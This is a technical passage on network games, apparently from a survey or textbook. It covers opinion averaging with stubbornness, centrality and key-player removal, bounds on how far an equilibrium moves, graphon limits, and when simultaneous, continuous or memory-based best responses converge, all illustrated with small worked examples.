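Take the opinion game and give everyone the same stubbornness θ > 0. Write β = 1/(1 + θ) for the share that the neighbours have in each best response. Then x_i = βσ_i + (1 − β)s_i, or, for all players at once, x = βPx + (1 − β)s. Solving for x gives

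x* = (I − βP)⁻¹(1 − β)s,

where I is the identity matrix. The limits on opinions never bind, because averages of numbers between 0 and 1 stay between 0 and 1. Since β is below 1, the inverse expands into a series:

x* = (1 − β)(s + βPs + β²P²s + β³P³s + …).

The entry of Pᵏ for persons i and j is the sum, over all walks of k steps from i to j, of the product of the weights along each walk. These include walks that visit someone more than once. Each row of Pᵏ sums to 1, and the factors (1 − β)βᵏ sum to 1 over k = 0, 1, 2, …, so every final opinion is a weighted average of private views. The weight of j's private view in i's final opinion is the probability that a random walk starting at i stops at j. Before each step, the walk stops with probability 1 − β; otherwise it moves to one of the current person's neighbours, chosen according to the weights in P.

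On the three-person line with θ = 1, these weights are as follows.

| Final opinion of | Left's view | Middle's view | Right's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 7/12 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Middle | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Right | 1/12 | 1/3 | 7/12 |
| Column total | 5/6 | 4/3 | 5/6 |

The last column is the equilibrium from before, when only the person on the right had a private view of 1. Each column's total is how much the sum of all opinions rises when that person's private view rises by one unit. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, calls this effect a player's "keyness" and shows that it is a form of Bonacich centrality that counts the walks ending at that player.

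In Ballester and colleagues' game, where players react to a weighted sum, a player's own effort depends on the other form, which counts the walks starting at that player. If the network is symmetric and everyone would do the same amount alone, the two forms coincide, so encouraging the most active player raises the total most. With averages, a player's own action need not reflect their influence on the total. Each row of the table sums to 1, so three people with the same private view would all express exactly that view, however central they were, but their influence on the total would still differ.

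### The same three people on three networks

In this example, only the links change, while the private views stay at (0, 0, 1) and θ stays at 1. On the one-way ring, the left person listens to the middle person, the middle to the right, and the right to the left.

| Network | Left | Middle | Right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1/12 | 1/6 | 7/12 | 5/6 |
| One-way ring | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1 |
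| Everyone linked | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1 |

We can check the ring by counting walks. A walk from the left person reaches the right person after 2, 5, 8, … steps, so the left person's opinion is ½(1/4 + 1/32 + 1/256 + …) = 1/7.

The ring and the fully linked network have the same sum of opinions because their weight matrices are doubly stochastic. Adding up x = βPx + (1 − β)s over all players then shows that opinions and private views have the same sum. Switching between two such networks can therefore change individual opinions but not their mean. On the line, the middle person receives four times as much weight as either end, so the dissenter at the end has less influence and the sum is only 5/6.

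Adding a link between the two ends of the line makes the network fully linked. Because players respond to averages, the new link also cuts the weight each end gives the middle person from 1 to 1/2. All three opinions rise if the dissenter is on the right, but if the dissenter is in the middle, all three fall, and the equilibrium moves from (1/3, 2/3, 1/3) to (1/5, 3/5, 1/5).

### Adding and moving links when efforts add up

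With weighted sums, a new link leaves the weights on existing links unchanged, so if efforts are complements, nobody's effort falls. Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2021), in *Structural Interventions in Networks*, calculate the change exactly for symmetric networks. A new link between i and j adds δx_j to i's best response and δx_i to j's, where δ is the strength of the network effect and x_i and x_j are the efforts in the new equilibrium. The old network would have the same equilibrium if i's and j's standalone efforts were higher by these amounts. The extra effort spreads along walks in the old network, so the old network's matrix is enough to calculate the new equilibrium.

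When three players on a line would each choose effort 1 alone and δ = 1/4, their equilibrium efforts are 10/7, 12/7 and 10/7. Linking the two end players raises all three efforts to 2. The new link adds ¼ × 2 = ½ to each end player's best response, so raising both end players' standalone efforts from 1 to 1.5 on the original line gives the same result.

Sun and colleagues also derive a rule for moving a link from one pair of players to another. If all standalone efforts are equal, the move raises total effort whenever the product of the two players' centralities, measured before the move, is higher for the new pair than for the old one. A move that fails this test may still raise total effort, because the rule rests on a linear approximation that understates the new total.

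### The key player

Ballester and colleagues asked which player's removal would reduce total effort most, with criminal networks as the main application. Their index for player i is

(i's effect on the total) × (i's effort) / m_ii,

where m_ii is the discounted number of walks that start and end at i, counting the walk of length zero. The reasoning is the same as for a new link. Suppose that, instead of removing i, we lower i's standalone effort. Each unit of reduction lowers i's equilibrium effort by m_ii, so a reduction of (i's effort)/m_ii brings it to zero. A player who does nothing has no influence on the others, so the result is the same as removal. Multiplying the reduction by i's effect on the total gives the index.

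The key player need not be the most active one. In an example from Ballester and colleagues' paper, two groups of five players are each fully linked internally, and an eleventh player links to two members of each group. With δ = 0.2 and standalone efforts of 1, the four members linked to the eleventh player exert 9.17 each, the eleventh exerts 8.33 and the remaining six exert 7.78 each. Removing the eleventh player lowers total effort the most, by 41.67, because it also cuts the groups off from each other. Removing one of the four more active players lowers it by 40.33.

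Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for network aggregative games*, derive the same index from a problem in which rumours shift people's private views and an authority can hold one person's opinion at its old value. This stops that person from spreading the rumour and also blocks rumours that would have passed through them, so on a network with one-way links, the best person to hold must have strong links in both directions. Suppose that on our line a rumour moves all three private views from 0 to 1. Without intervention, everyone ends at 1. If the authority holds the middle person at 0, the two ends stop at 1/2 and the sum is 1. If it holds an end at 0, the middle person reaches 5/7 and the other end 6/7, for a sum of about 1.57. The index identifies the best person to hold when the authority must choose before it knows where rumours will start. If it knows that only the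 person on the right has heard one, it should hold that person.

Finding the best group to remove is harder than finding the best individual. Sun and colleagues show that picking players one after another by their individual index can miss the best group, because players with strong links to each other partly duplicate each other's effect. The index also assumes that effort varies continuously. When players can only act or not act, as in *Network Threshold Games* (2024), someone who looks peripheral can be the key player if removing them causes a cascade in which others stop acting.

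### A limit on how far the equilibrium can move

Formulas like these need linear best responses. For general costs and constraints, Parise and Ozdaglar prove an upper limit on the distance between the old and new equilibria. Let P̄ and ȳ be the original network and cost parameters, and P and y the new ones. Then

‖x* − x̄*‖² ≤ (ℓ/η)² (Δ²‖P − P̄‖² + ‖y − ȳ‖²).

Here ‖P − P̄‖ is the spectral norm of the change in weights, and Δ is the largest norm of any permitted action vector. The constant ℓ bounds how fast marginal costs can change with actions, aggregates and parameters. The constant η comes from the uniform P-function property, which every uniqueness condition in the previous section's table guarantees. A bound like this, where the response is at most a constant times the change, is called Lipschitz continuity.

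The theorem requires smooth costs that are strongly convex in a player's own action, and closed, convex action sets. These sets must also be bounded if the network changes, but they need not be if only the parameters change. Only the original game needs the P-function property. The new game may have several equilibria, and the bound holds for each of them.

The opinion game allows a sharper bound. Let a be the most that the new weights would change anyone's neighbour aggregate if opinions stayed at the old equilibrium, and let m be the most that anyone's opinion changes between the two equilibria. The new weights change a person's aggregate by at most a, and changes in other people's opinions change it by at most m, so m ≤ β(a + m), which rearranges to m ≤ a/θ. If we link the two ends of the line with the dissenter on the right, the left person's aggregate would rise from 1/6 to 3/8 before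 any opinions changed, so no opinion can change by more than 5/24, or about 0.21. The largest actual change is 0.12.

As stubbornness approaches zero, the limit a/θ grows without bound. Substitutes behave similarly near the uniqueness threshold. Suppose two players have best responses max{0, a_i − δx_j}, and player 1's motivation a_1 rises from 1 to 1.02 while a_2 stays at 1. At δ = 0.9, their efforts move from 0.53 each to 0.63 and 0.43. At δ = 0.99, they move from 0.50 each to 1.02 and 0, so player 2 free rides completely, although the equilibrium is unique both before and after the change.

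### Rates of change

For small changes, Parise and Ozdaglar also give the exact rate at which the equilibrium moves with a cost parameter y while the network stays fixed:

dx*/dy = −(H − HA′(AHA′)⁻¹AH) ∂F/∂y,  with H = (∂F/∂x)⁻¹.

F is the list of marginal costs, and A has one row for each constraint that holds with equality. H alone would give the response without constraints, and the second term removes the part that the constraints block. On the line with θ = 1, the entry of H for the effect of a change at the right person on the left person is 1/6. If an authority fixes the middle person's action, the second term is also 1/6 and cancels this effect, because every walk between the ends passes through the middle.

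This formula needs more than the Lipschitz bound does:

- Linear equations and inequalities must describe each action set, and some permitted action must satisfy all the inequalities strictly.
- The matrix ∂F/∂x plus its transpose must be positive definite at the equilibrium, which strong monotonicity guarantees.
- The rows of A must be linearly independent.
- Strict complementarity must hold. For a player at its lower limit of zero, this means that its marginal cost there is positive, so that it would lose by doing slightly more.

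The last condition is hard to check in advance, because it depends on where the equilibrium turns out to be.

In the opinion game, differentiating x = βPx + (1 − β)s with respect to the link weights gives dx* = β(I − βP)⁻¹(dP)x*. Shifting attention from one person to another therefore changes the equilibrium only to the extent that their opinions differ. If the left person on our line moves a tenth of their attention from the middle person, at 1/6, to the dissenter, at 7/12, the opinions of the left person, the middle person and the dissenter rise by about 0.024, 0.007 and 0.003.

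### Where smooth change fails

Games with substitutes often violate strict complementarity at some parameter value, because players drop out. An example is a line of three players with x_i = max{0, 1 − δ × (sum of neighbours' efforts)}. While all three are active, the middle player exerts (1 − 2δ)/(1 − 2δ²) and each end player exerts (1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ²). The middle player's effort falls as δ grows and reaches zero at δ = 1/2. For 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, the equilibrium is (1, 0, 1).

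The equilibrium is continuous at δ = 1/2, but its rate of change jumps there. Just below that point, the middle player's effort falls at a rate of 4 per unit of δ, and just above it the rate is zero. At the point itself, the middle player exerts no effort and its marginal cost is exactly zero, so strict complementarity fails and no single derivative exists. Misiak and Dziubiński cite a result of Bramoullé and colleagues that, on any given network, inactive players are at this boundary for only finitely many values of δ.

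When δ = 0.6, linking the two end players moves the equilibrium from (1, 0, 1) to 1/2.2, or about 0.45, for each player, and total effort falls from 2 to 1.36. The end players now free ride on each other, which leaves too little effort for the middle player to rely on entirely, so it starts to contribute. With complements, the same link would have raised everyone's effort.

We can trace this change by raising the weight g of the new link from 0 to 1. Until g = 1/3, the middle player remains inactive and the effort of each end player falls from 1 to 0.83. The middle player then becomes active, which discourages the end players further, and their effort immediately starts to fall two and a half times as fast. The equilibrium is unique and continuous in g throughout this range, but anyone who extrapolated from a small value of g would miss the middle player's entry and predict too much effort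 from the end players.

The direction of change can reverse when a game has several equilibria. In Parise and Ozdaglar's two-player race, total effort increases with the strength of the network effect γ until γ = 0.4866. Above that value, the equilibrium with equal efforts is unstable, so gradual best responses lead away from it after a small disturbance. One player dominates in the stable equilibria, and total effort there falls as γ rises. In games with only complements, total effort in the highest equilibrium always increases with the network effect, while in games with only substitutes it always decreases.

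### Networks known only statistically

Researchers rarely know every link in a large population, but they may know how likely people of different kinds are to be connected. Parise and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Graphon games*, treat the network as a random draw from a graphon, a symmetric function W(t, u) with values between 0 and 1. Each of N players receives a random type between 0 and 1. Players of types t and u then have either a link of weight W(t, u) or, with probability W(t, u), a link of weight 1. Each player reacts to the weighted sum of the others' actions divided by N, which is generally not a weighted average because the weights, once divided by N, need not sum to 1.

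The graphon game is the limit of sampled network games as the number of players grows. It has a player for every type, and the player of type t reacts to an aggregate, the integral of W(t, u)s(u) over all u, where s(u) is the action of type u. Solving it can take far fewer equations than solving the games it approximates. In one example, a school has two groups, with 25% and 75% of the students. Any two students are friends with probability 0.8 within a group and 0.1 across groups, and each student's best response is an effort of 1 plus 0.8 times the aggregate. The graphon game reduces to two equations, one per group, which give an effort of 1.33 in the smaller group and 1.97 in the larger. In sampled schools with 16 students, efforts vary a good deal within each group, but with 250 students they are nearly the same within each group.

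The convergence theorem makes four assumptions:

- All players have the same payoff function, which is smooth and strongly concave in their own action.
- All have the same convex, closed and bounded action set.
- The ratio r of network influence to own curvature, times the largest eigenvalue λ of the graphon, is below 1, which makes the limit equilibrium unique.
- The graphon is Lipschitz continuous with some constant L, except for jumps at finitely many boundaries between blocks of types, such as the two groups in the school.

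Let Ω be the number of those boundaries and p a small probability that we are willing to accept. For large enough N, with probability at least 1 − p, every equilibrium of the sampled game with weighted links lies within

2K √((L² − Ω²)d² + Ωd),  where d = 1/N + √(8 log(N/p)/N),

of the graphon equilibrium. The constant K is r times the greatest possible action, divided by 1 − rλ. Distance here is the root mean square difference across players, so a few individuals may be much further off. With links of weight 1, the bound has an extra term, K√(4 log(2N/p)/N), and holds with probability at least 1 − 2p.

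The proof turns the sampled network into a graphon made of N × N constant blocks and compares it with the original graphon using a bound like the Lipschitz bound above. It then uses known results on how close a sampled network comes to its graphon. If the graphon has no jumps, the error shrinks like √(log N/N), and with jumps the guaranteed rate slows to (log N/N)^(1/4). When the population grows from 100 to 10,000, these rates imply an error about 7 times smaller without jumps and less than 3 times smaller with them.

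The rate is more informative than the bound. In another of Parise and Ozdaglar's examples, homeowners along a street influence near neighbours more than distant ones. With complements of strength 0.5, the limit efforts range from 1 at the ends of the street to 1.07 in the middle. For 2,000 homeowners and p = 0.05, the error bound is about 0.87, more than ten times the range of efforts. Yet in the simulations, the sampled equilibria are already close to the limit curve at that size.

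A planner with a budget for encouraging effort can target people by their type, using the graphon's leading eigenfunction, instead of mapping every link. If efforts are complements and the graphon has no jumps, the gap in average welfare between this policy and a comparable one based on the full network shrinks like √(log N/N) as the number of people, N, grows.

*Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025) weakens several of these assumptions. It extends convergence to games that unfold over time under random shocks, and allows players to differ in their payoffs. It still requires the graphon to be Lipschitz continuous within blocks when networks are sampled at random, but it also covers given sequences of networks without any continuity assumption. The error bound for a given sequence has two terms. The first is proportional to the square root of the cut norm, which is the largest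 difference between the network and the graphon in the total link weight between any two groups of players. The second accounts for differences in the players' characteristics.

Otsuka (2025), in *Graphon games and an idealized limit of large network games*, drops the assumptions of symmetry and uniqueness. If a sequence of network games converges to a graphon game, and approximate equilibria of those games converge with errors that shrink to zero, their limit is an equilibrium of the graphon game. Conversely, for every sequence of network games that converges to the graphon game, each graphon equilibrium is the limit of such approximate equilibria. An earlier result by Rokade and Parise guaranteed this converse for only one sequence of sampled networks. Because the converse concerns approximate equilibria, a large finite game need not have an exact equilibrium near each graphon equilibrium.

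Most of these results concern dense networks, in which the number of links per player grows in proportion to the population size N. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* allows sparser samples if the aggregate is rescaled for the sparsity, but the expected number of links per player must still grow faster than log N. This excludes networks in which people have about 20 friends each, however large the population is.

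## When all players respond at once

A game can have a single equilibrium that its players never reach. Whether they reach it depends on who moves when. In the simplest case, all players respond at once in each round. When they react to a weighted average of their neighbours' actions, play converges from any starting point if each player's response always changes by less than that average does. If responses change by as much or more, play can cycle forever.

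### One round of play

Each round has three steps:

1. Player i reads its neighbour aggregate σ_i.
2. It computes its best response, which may require projection onto its constraint set.
3. It announces this action to the players who listen to it, and everyone averages the announcements they hear to get their next aggregate.

Nobody announces until everyone has chosen, so each player responds to what the others did in the previous round.

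### Why the distance shrinks

Parise and colleagues prove convergence by showing that the update is a contraction. They compare two runs of the same game that start from different actions. The distance between the runs is the square root of the sum of the players' squared gaps, with each gap measured using Q. They then bound how much each part of the round can change this distance.

Averaging turns gaps between actions into gaps between aggregates, and multiplies the total distance by at most the spectral norm ‖P‖.

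Under this cost, if player i's aggregate differs by d between the two runs, its unconstrained responses differ by −(q_i Q)⁻¹Cd. The coupling factor r_i is the largest possible ratio of the length of this vector to the length of d. When actions are single numbers and Q = 1, r_i = |C|/q_i.

Projecting two points onto a convex set never increases the distance between them. Suppose a segment joins the two projections, with a plane at right angles to it at each end. Neither original point can lie on the side of its own plane that faces the other plane, because some point on the segment would then be nearer to it than its projection. The original points are therefore at least as far apart as the planes, which are as far apart as the projections.

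A full round thus multiplies the distance by at most r‖P‖, where r is the largest r_i. Parise and colleagues' theorem guarantees convergence to a unique equilibrium if ‖P‖ ≤ 1 and the matrix

M_i = [q_i Q, −C; −C′, q_i Q]

is positive definite for every player. The condition on M_i is equivalent to r_i < 1. For any vectors u and v, M_i gives the number q_i u′Qu − 2u′Cv + q_i v′Qv. For a given v, this is smallest at u = (q_i Q)⁻¹Cv, where it equals q_i times the squared length of v minus the squared length of u. It is positive for every nonzero v exactly when a change in the aggregate always produces a smaller change in the response.

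In one dimension with Q = 1, the condition is |C| < q_i. The opinion game has C = −1 and q_i = 1 + θ_i, so the condition holds for any positive stubbornness θ_i. In Parise and colleagues' electricity model, a building incurs a penalty of ρ_i times the squared deviation from its planned use, and the price rises by λ per unit of average demand. The condition is then ρ_i > λ/2. Their simulations use λ = 2 and ρ_i = 0.1, a tenth of the threshold, so they switch to an update with memory.

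The proof also shows that after k rounds, the distance to the equilibrium is at most (r‖P‖)ᵏ times the initial distance. In the opinion game with ‖P‖ = 1, the least stubborn person's θ determines this bound. If that person has θ = 1, the distance at least halves every round, so 17 rounds are enough to reduce it by a factor of 100,000. With θ = 0.1, the same reduction could take 121 rounds.

The rate does not depend directly on the number of players. Parise and colleagues simulated populations of up to 500 people with opinions on two topics and θ = 1. They used fully linked networks, one-way rings and small-world networks, which are rings with random shortcuts, and stopped each run once no aggregate changed by more than 0.00001 in a round. Runs took 7 to 14 rounds on average, and population size made little difference.

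### Which networks satisfy the condition

For weighted averages, the network condition means that ‖P‖ is exactly 1. Every doubly stochastic matrix satisfies this. Parise and colleagues show it by using the fact that the spectral norm is at most the square root of the product of the largest row sum and the largest column sum. Doubly stochastic matrices include every symmetric matrix whose rows sum to 1, and also the one-way ring, which is not symmetric.

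No other row-stochastic matrix qualifies. Let **1** be the vector of ones, which P leaves unchanged. If ‖P‖ = 1, then P stretches no vector by a larger factor than it stretches **1**, so P′P**1** = **1**. Substituting P**1** = **1** gives P′**1** = **1**, so the columns also sum to 1. When people on a connected friendship network give all their friends equal weight, the condition therefore holds only if everyone has the same number of friends.

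The three-person line fails this test with a spectral norm of √2, but with θ = 1 the largest gap between two runs still halves every round. This happens for a reason that applies to every network with weighted averages. Averaging never increases the largest gap, and the response then multiplies it by at most r, so r < 1 guarantees convergence without any condition on ‖P‖.

### Weighted sums and unequal reactions

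When players react to weighted sums, the network can amplify gaps under either measure of distance. Parise and Ozdaglar prove that simultaneous best responses converge from any starting point if κ1 exceeds κ2 times either the network's spectral norm or its maximum row sum. Either condition also guarantees a unique equilibrium.

Both results follow from a contraction in which we measure each player's gap in that player's own unit. Let R_ij be the most that player i's response can change per unit change in player j's action. Suppose there are positive units c_i and a number r < 1 such that Σ_j R_ij c_j ≤ r c_i for every player i. If every player i's gap is at most m c_i before a round, then it is at most r m c_i afterwards.

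Such units exist exactly when the spectral radius of R, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* (Bracale and Michailidis, 2026) uses this condition for consumers who influence each other's purchases, including cases where influence is one-way or negative. The spectral radius is never larger than the spectral norm or the maximum row sum, so this condition covers more games than requiring either of those to be below 1.

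The two players from the exact uniqueness test react to each other with strengths 4 and 1/5. Player 1's next gap is four times player 2's current gap, so both standard measures fail. But player 2's next gap is only a fifth of player 1's current gap, so after two rounds each player's gap is 0.8 times what it was. The spectral radius is √0.8, or about 0.89. The decrease is steady every round if we measure player 1's gap in units about 4.5 times as large as player 2's.

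If three players react only to a fourth, who reacts to nobody, the spectral radius is zero. The fourth player takes its final action in the first round, and the other three respond in the second. After that, nobody changes their action, however strong the reactions are.

Bracale and Michailidis's condition also covers nonlinear responses. In one of their models, x_i is the probability that a consumer adopts a product, and the best response is the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s combines the product's own appeal with δ times the neighbours' average, σ_i. The curve's slope is at most 1/4, so simultaneous responses converge if δ < 4. If δ > 4, there can be several equilibria. For example, when s = δ(σ_i − 1/2), there is one equilibrium where everyone adopts with probability 1/2, one with high adoption and one with low adoption.

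### Players who overshoot

The smallest-eigenvalue condition guarantees a unique equilibrium for substitutes on symmetric networks, but Parise and Ozdaglar show that it does not guarantee convergence when everyone moves at once. In their counterexample, four players are all linked to each other, and each has the best response

x_i = max{0, 1 − 1.5 × (average of the other three)}.

In the only equilibrium, each player exerts 0.4. If all four start at 0, each sees that nobody is contributing and moves to 1. Each then sees that the others are contributing plenty and returns to 0. They alternate between all 0 and all 1 forever.

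Play can fail to converge even when it starts close to the equilibrium of 0.4. If all four players start at 0.41, the next rounds bring them to 0.385, 0.4225 and 0.366, because each round multiplies the error by −1.5. Within a dozen rounds they are jumping between 0 and 1. Differences between the players shrink, because a player who exerts more effort than the rest faces a smaller total from the others. If two players start at 0.4 and the other two at 0.5 and 0.3, the errors cancel out in the total and halve every round. Play converges only if the errors cancel exactly, so any small disturbance to the total would prevent convergence.

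This game has a potential function, one function of all actions that improves whenever a single player improves. Here a lower value is better:

U = ½Σ_i x_i² + ½Σ_{i<j} x_i x_j − Σ_i x_i.

When all four players are at 0, U is 0. U falls to −0.5 if one player moves to 1 alone, but rises to 1 if all four move together, because each player ignored the other three moves when calculating a response. When players move one at a time, each move lowers U, and play converges.

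*Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks* (Gentil and Bhaya, 2026) gives an exact test for convergence in quadratic potential games without binding constraints. If the potential is u′Su plus linear terms, where S is positive definite and D is its diagonal part, simultaneous best responses converge from every starting point if and only if 2D − S is positive definite. The matrix 2D − S has the same diagonal as S, but the sign of every interaction between players is reversed.

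We can apply the test to a symmetric network where all players react to a weighted sum with strength δ. For substitutes, S is proportional to I + δP, and the test requires I − δP to be positive definite. Whether the equilibrium is unique depends on the smallest eigenvalue of P, but convergence under simultaneous play also depends on the largest. If four players are all linked to each other and δ = 1/2, the eigenvalues of P are 3 and −1. The smallest gives 1 − 1/2 > 0, so the equilibrium is unique, but the largest gives 1 − 3/2 < 0, so simultaneous play does not converge.

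In this linear setting, simultaneous play has the same convergence threshold for substitutes as for complements, because changing the sign of all reactions does not change how fast errors grow. Substitutes can have a unique equilibrium at higher strengths than complements, but this advantage does not extend to convergence. In the earlier example of 101 fully linked players who react to averages, the equilibrium is unique for any strength below 100, but simultaneous responses reliably reach it only for strengths below 1. The thresholds for uniqueness and convergence are the same on networks made of two groups with links only between the groups.

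Gentil and Bhaya's players are outsiders, such as rival campaigns, who each push a population's opinions towards their own goal and incur a penalty of γ times the square of their effort. Gentil and Bhaya prove that two such players always converge if the opinions stay fixed while they adjust. With more players, convergence can fail. Suppose p campaigns all push in the same direction with the same strength, scaled so that one unit of effort moves the opinions a distance of 1. Each campaign cuts its effort by 1/(1 + γ) for every unit that the others add. An error shared by all campaigns is therefore multiplied in size by (p − 1)/(1 + γ) each round, so convergence requires γ > p − 2, which means γ > 1 for three campaigns and γ > 8 for ten. If the opinions also move after each round, convergence needs a separate test that tracks opinions and efforts together.

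Overshooting can also occur in games with several equilibria. If two players have the same response function and there is an equilibrium in which one does a lot and the other a little, they can also cycle between both doing a lot and both doing a little. In Parise and Ozdaglar's race with γ = 1, for example, efforts of 5 and 1 form an equilibrium. If both players start at 1, they both jump to 5, become discouraged and drop back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever.

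### Copying and passing opinions round

If responses change exactly as much as the aggregates, the update is nonexpansive but not a contraction, and whether play converges depends on the pattern of links. *Asynchronous and time-varying proximal type dynamics in multi-agent network games* (Cenedese, Belgioioso and colleagues, 2019) gives the smallest example of non-convergence. Two players each want to match the other, so each copies the other's last action. If they start at 0 and 1, they swap actions every round and never agree. Their weight matrix is doubly stochastic, so ‖P‖ = 1, but because |C| = q_i, M_i is only positive semidefinite, not positive definite.

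Parise and colleagues mention a larger one-way ring of followers, meaning people with no stubbornness. On our ring of three, opinions that start at (0, 0, 1) become (0, 1, 0), then (1, 0, 0), then (0, 0, 1) again, so the dissenting opinion moves round the ring without changing.

One stubborn person is enough to stop this. Suppose the person on the right has θ = 1 and private view 1. Each time an opinion goes around the ring, this person halves its distance from 1, so everyone's opinion approaches 1 and the error halves every three rounds. A lemma of Gentil and Bhaya establishes more generally that, when opinions are unconstrained, simultaneous averaging converges to a single equilibrium from every start unless some group of people listen only to each other and none of them is stubborn. Parise and colleagues' result assumes positive stubbornness for everyone, which is therefore not necessary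 for convergence in these games.

Within a group of followers who can all influence each other, directly or through others, whether opinions settle depends on the lengths of the loops along which they return to their source. Gentil and Bhaya define the network's period as the greatest common divisor of these lengths. All loops on the three-person line have even length, so its period is 2 and opinions can alternate forever. The one-way ring of three has period 3. When all three people are linked to each other, the network has loops of lengths 2 and 3, so its period is 1 and followers reach agreement. From (0, 0, 1) they move to (1/2, 1/2, 0), then (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), and approach 1/3 each.

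Giving people some weight on their own current opinion creates loops of length 1, which also makes the period 1. If the two copiers keep a weight of 0.1 on their own last action, their disagreement shrinks by a fifth each round, though they keep swapping which of them has the higher action. Cenedese and colleagues prove that simultaneous play converges if every player puts positive weight on their own action and the network is strongly connected, meaning that every player can influence every other, directly or through others. Each player's cost can be half the squared distance between their action and their weighted average, plus any convex function of their own action, with actions restricted to a convex and compact set. Play converges to a network equilibrium, in which players treat their averages as fixed. A later section explains how this can differ from a Nash equilibrium.

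The proof needs a distance that averaging never increases, and on networks that are not doubly stochastic the ordinary one fails. *Towards time-varying proximal dynamics in Multi-Agent Network Games* (2018) obtains suitable weights for the players by solving a matrix inequality. Cenedese and colleagues read them directly off the network. They choose positive weights π_i with Σ_i π_i P_ij = π_j for every j, and multiply each player's squared gap by π_i. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so for gaps d_j,

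Σ_i π_i (Σ_j P_ij d_j)² ≤ Σ_i π_i Σ_j P_ij d_j² = Σ_j π_j d_j².

On the three-person line, these weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The middle person counts as much as the two ends together, so a change in that person's action no longer grows in length when it reaches both ends.

### Continuous time

The cycles above require players to jump all the way to their best responses. In continuous time, players instead move gradually towards a target that changes as they go:

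dx_i/dt = (best response to σ_i) − x_i.

When the four players who overshoot in discrete rounds adjust continuously instead, their common effort x follows dx/dt = 1 − 2.5x while x is below 2/3. Starting from 0, x rises towards 0.4 without passing it. Each player's target falls as the others' efforts rise, whereas in discrete rounds players learn of each other's increases only after completing their own.

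Parise and Ozdaglar prove that continuous best responses converge from any starting point if marginal costs are strongly monotone and each player's cost is quadratic in its own action, though the effect of the aggregate can be nonlinear. The proof uses a function V that measures how far players are from best responding. When no constraint binds, V is half the squared distance between actions and best responses, weighted by the curvature of the costs. Strong monotonicity makes V fall continuously until that distance is zero. In discrete rounds, players move in the same direction as in continuous time, but a full step can carry them past the lowest point of V to where it rises again.

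This result does not depend on the game having a potential function. Parise and Ozdaglar change one of the four players so that it adds 1.5 units of effort for each unit that the others exert in total, while the others still cut back by half a unit for each unit they face. The game remains strongly monotone but has no potential. In simultaneous play from zero, the changed player soon cycles through efforts of 3.25, 1 and 1, while each of the others cycles through 0, 0 and 0.5. High effort by the changed player makes the others stop exerting effort, so it cuts back, and they then start again. In this game, the oscillation continues if players move one at a time but stops if they adjust continuously.

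| Game | Simultaneous rounds | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| Two copiers, starting at 0 and 1 | Swap forever | Meet at 1/2 |
| Three followers on a one-way ring, starting at (0, 0, 1) | Opinions circulate, repeating every 3 rounds | Agree on 1/3 |
| Four linked players with substitutes, starting at 0 | Alternate between all 0 and all 1 | 0.4 each |
| The same four, one of them an imitator | Cycle with period 3 | 1.53 for the imitator, 0.12 for each of the others |

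The theorem does not cover the copiers and the followers, because their marginal costs are not strongly monotone, but their equations are linear and easy to solve directly. Both weight matrices are doubly stochastic, so the average opinion stays constant while the differences shrink to zero.

For substitutes of unequal strength on a symmetric network, marginal costs may not be monotone even under the smallest-eigenvalue condition, and Parise and Ozdaglar prove only local convergence. When actions are single numbers and costs are quadratic in a player's own action, continuous play converges to the equilibrium if it starts close enough, provided that every player whose equilibrium action is at a limit of the allowed range would strictly lose by moving away from that limit.

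## Responding with memory of past averages

Players who adjust continuously avoid many of the cycles that occur when players jump to their best responses. Players who move in rounds can get much the same effect by responding to a mixture of their neighbours' latest average action and earlier averages.

### The rule

In the algorithm of Parise and colleagues, each player i keeps a signal z_i, its running estimate of what its neighbours do on average. A round has three steps:

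1. Player i takes the action that minimises its cost when it treats z_i as its neighbours' average.
2. The players exchange their actions, and player i computes its new neighbour aggregate σ_i.
3. Player i replaces z_i with (1 − λ)z_i + λσ_i.

The number λ is the weight on new information, and λ = 1 gives plain best responses. The Krasnoselskij rule keeps λ fixed between 0 and 1. The Mann rule replaces λ with a step α_k that shrinks towards zero as the round number k grows. These steps must add up to infinity, because otherwise the signals might stop short of an equilibrium. Steps of 1/k meet this requirement, but steps of 1/k² shrink too fast.

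A player stores only one signal, but every past average contributes to it. With λ = 0.4, the latest average has weight 0.4, the one before it 0.24 and the one before that 0.144.

Mixing does not change the equilibria, because the signals stop changing only when each z_i equals σ_i. At that point, every player is best-responding to its neighbours' current actions.

Cenedese and colleagues mix actions instead of signals, so a player moves only a fraction of the way to its best response. If the two versions start from matching values, the signals in the signal-mixing version always equal the neighbour aggregates in the action-mixing version, so for a fixed λ either both converge or neither does. The actions differ along the way because, with mixed signals, each action is a full best response to the player's own signal, which matters for the incentives discussed below.

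### Why mixing stops the cycles

Two players who copy each other swap actions forever. If their signals differ by d, a full update changes the difference to −d. Mixing the old and updated signals, with weight λ on the updated one, changes it to (1 − λ)d − λd = (1 − 2λ)d. The difference shrinks for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, and λ = 1/2 removes it in one round.

The same remedy works for every nonexpansive map that has an equilibrium. Let T be the full update, x the current state and x* an equilibrium. For the mixed state x⁺ = (1 − λ)x + λT(x), expanding the square gives

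‖x⁺ − x*‖² = (1 − λ)‖x − x*‖² + λ‖T(x) − x*‖² − λ(1 − λ)‖T(x) − x‖².

Since T never increases the distance to x*, the first two terms sum to at most ‖x − x*‖². The last term reduces the distance further, and the reduction is larger when the full update would move the state further. In a cycle, full updates move the state between points on a sphere centred on the equilibrium, so an update that goes only part of the way ends inside the sphere, closer to the equilibrium.

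Convergence can still be slow on a large ring. On the one-way ring of three followers with λ = 1/2, opinions of (0, 0, 1) become (0, 1/2, 1/2) and then (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and the distance from agreement halves every round. On a ring of 500 followers, λ = 1/2 is still the best fixed choice, but the most persistent pattern of disagreement takes about 35,000 rounds to halve.

### When responses overshoot

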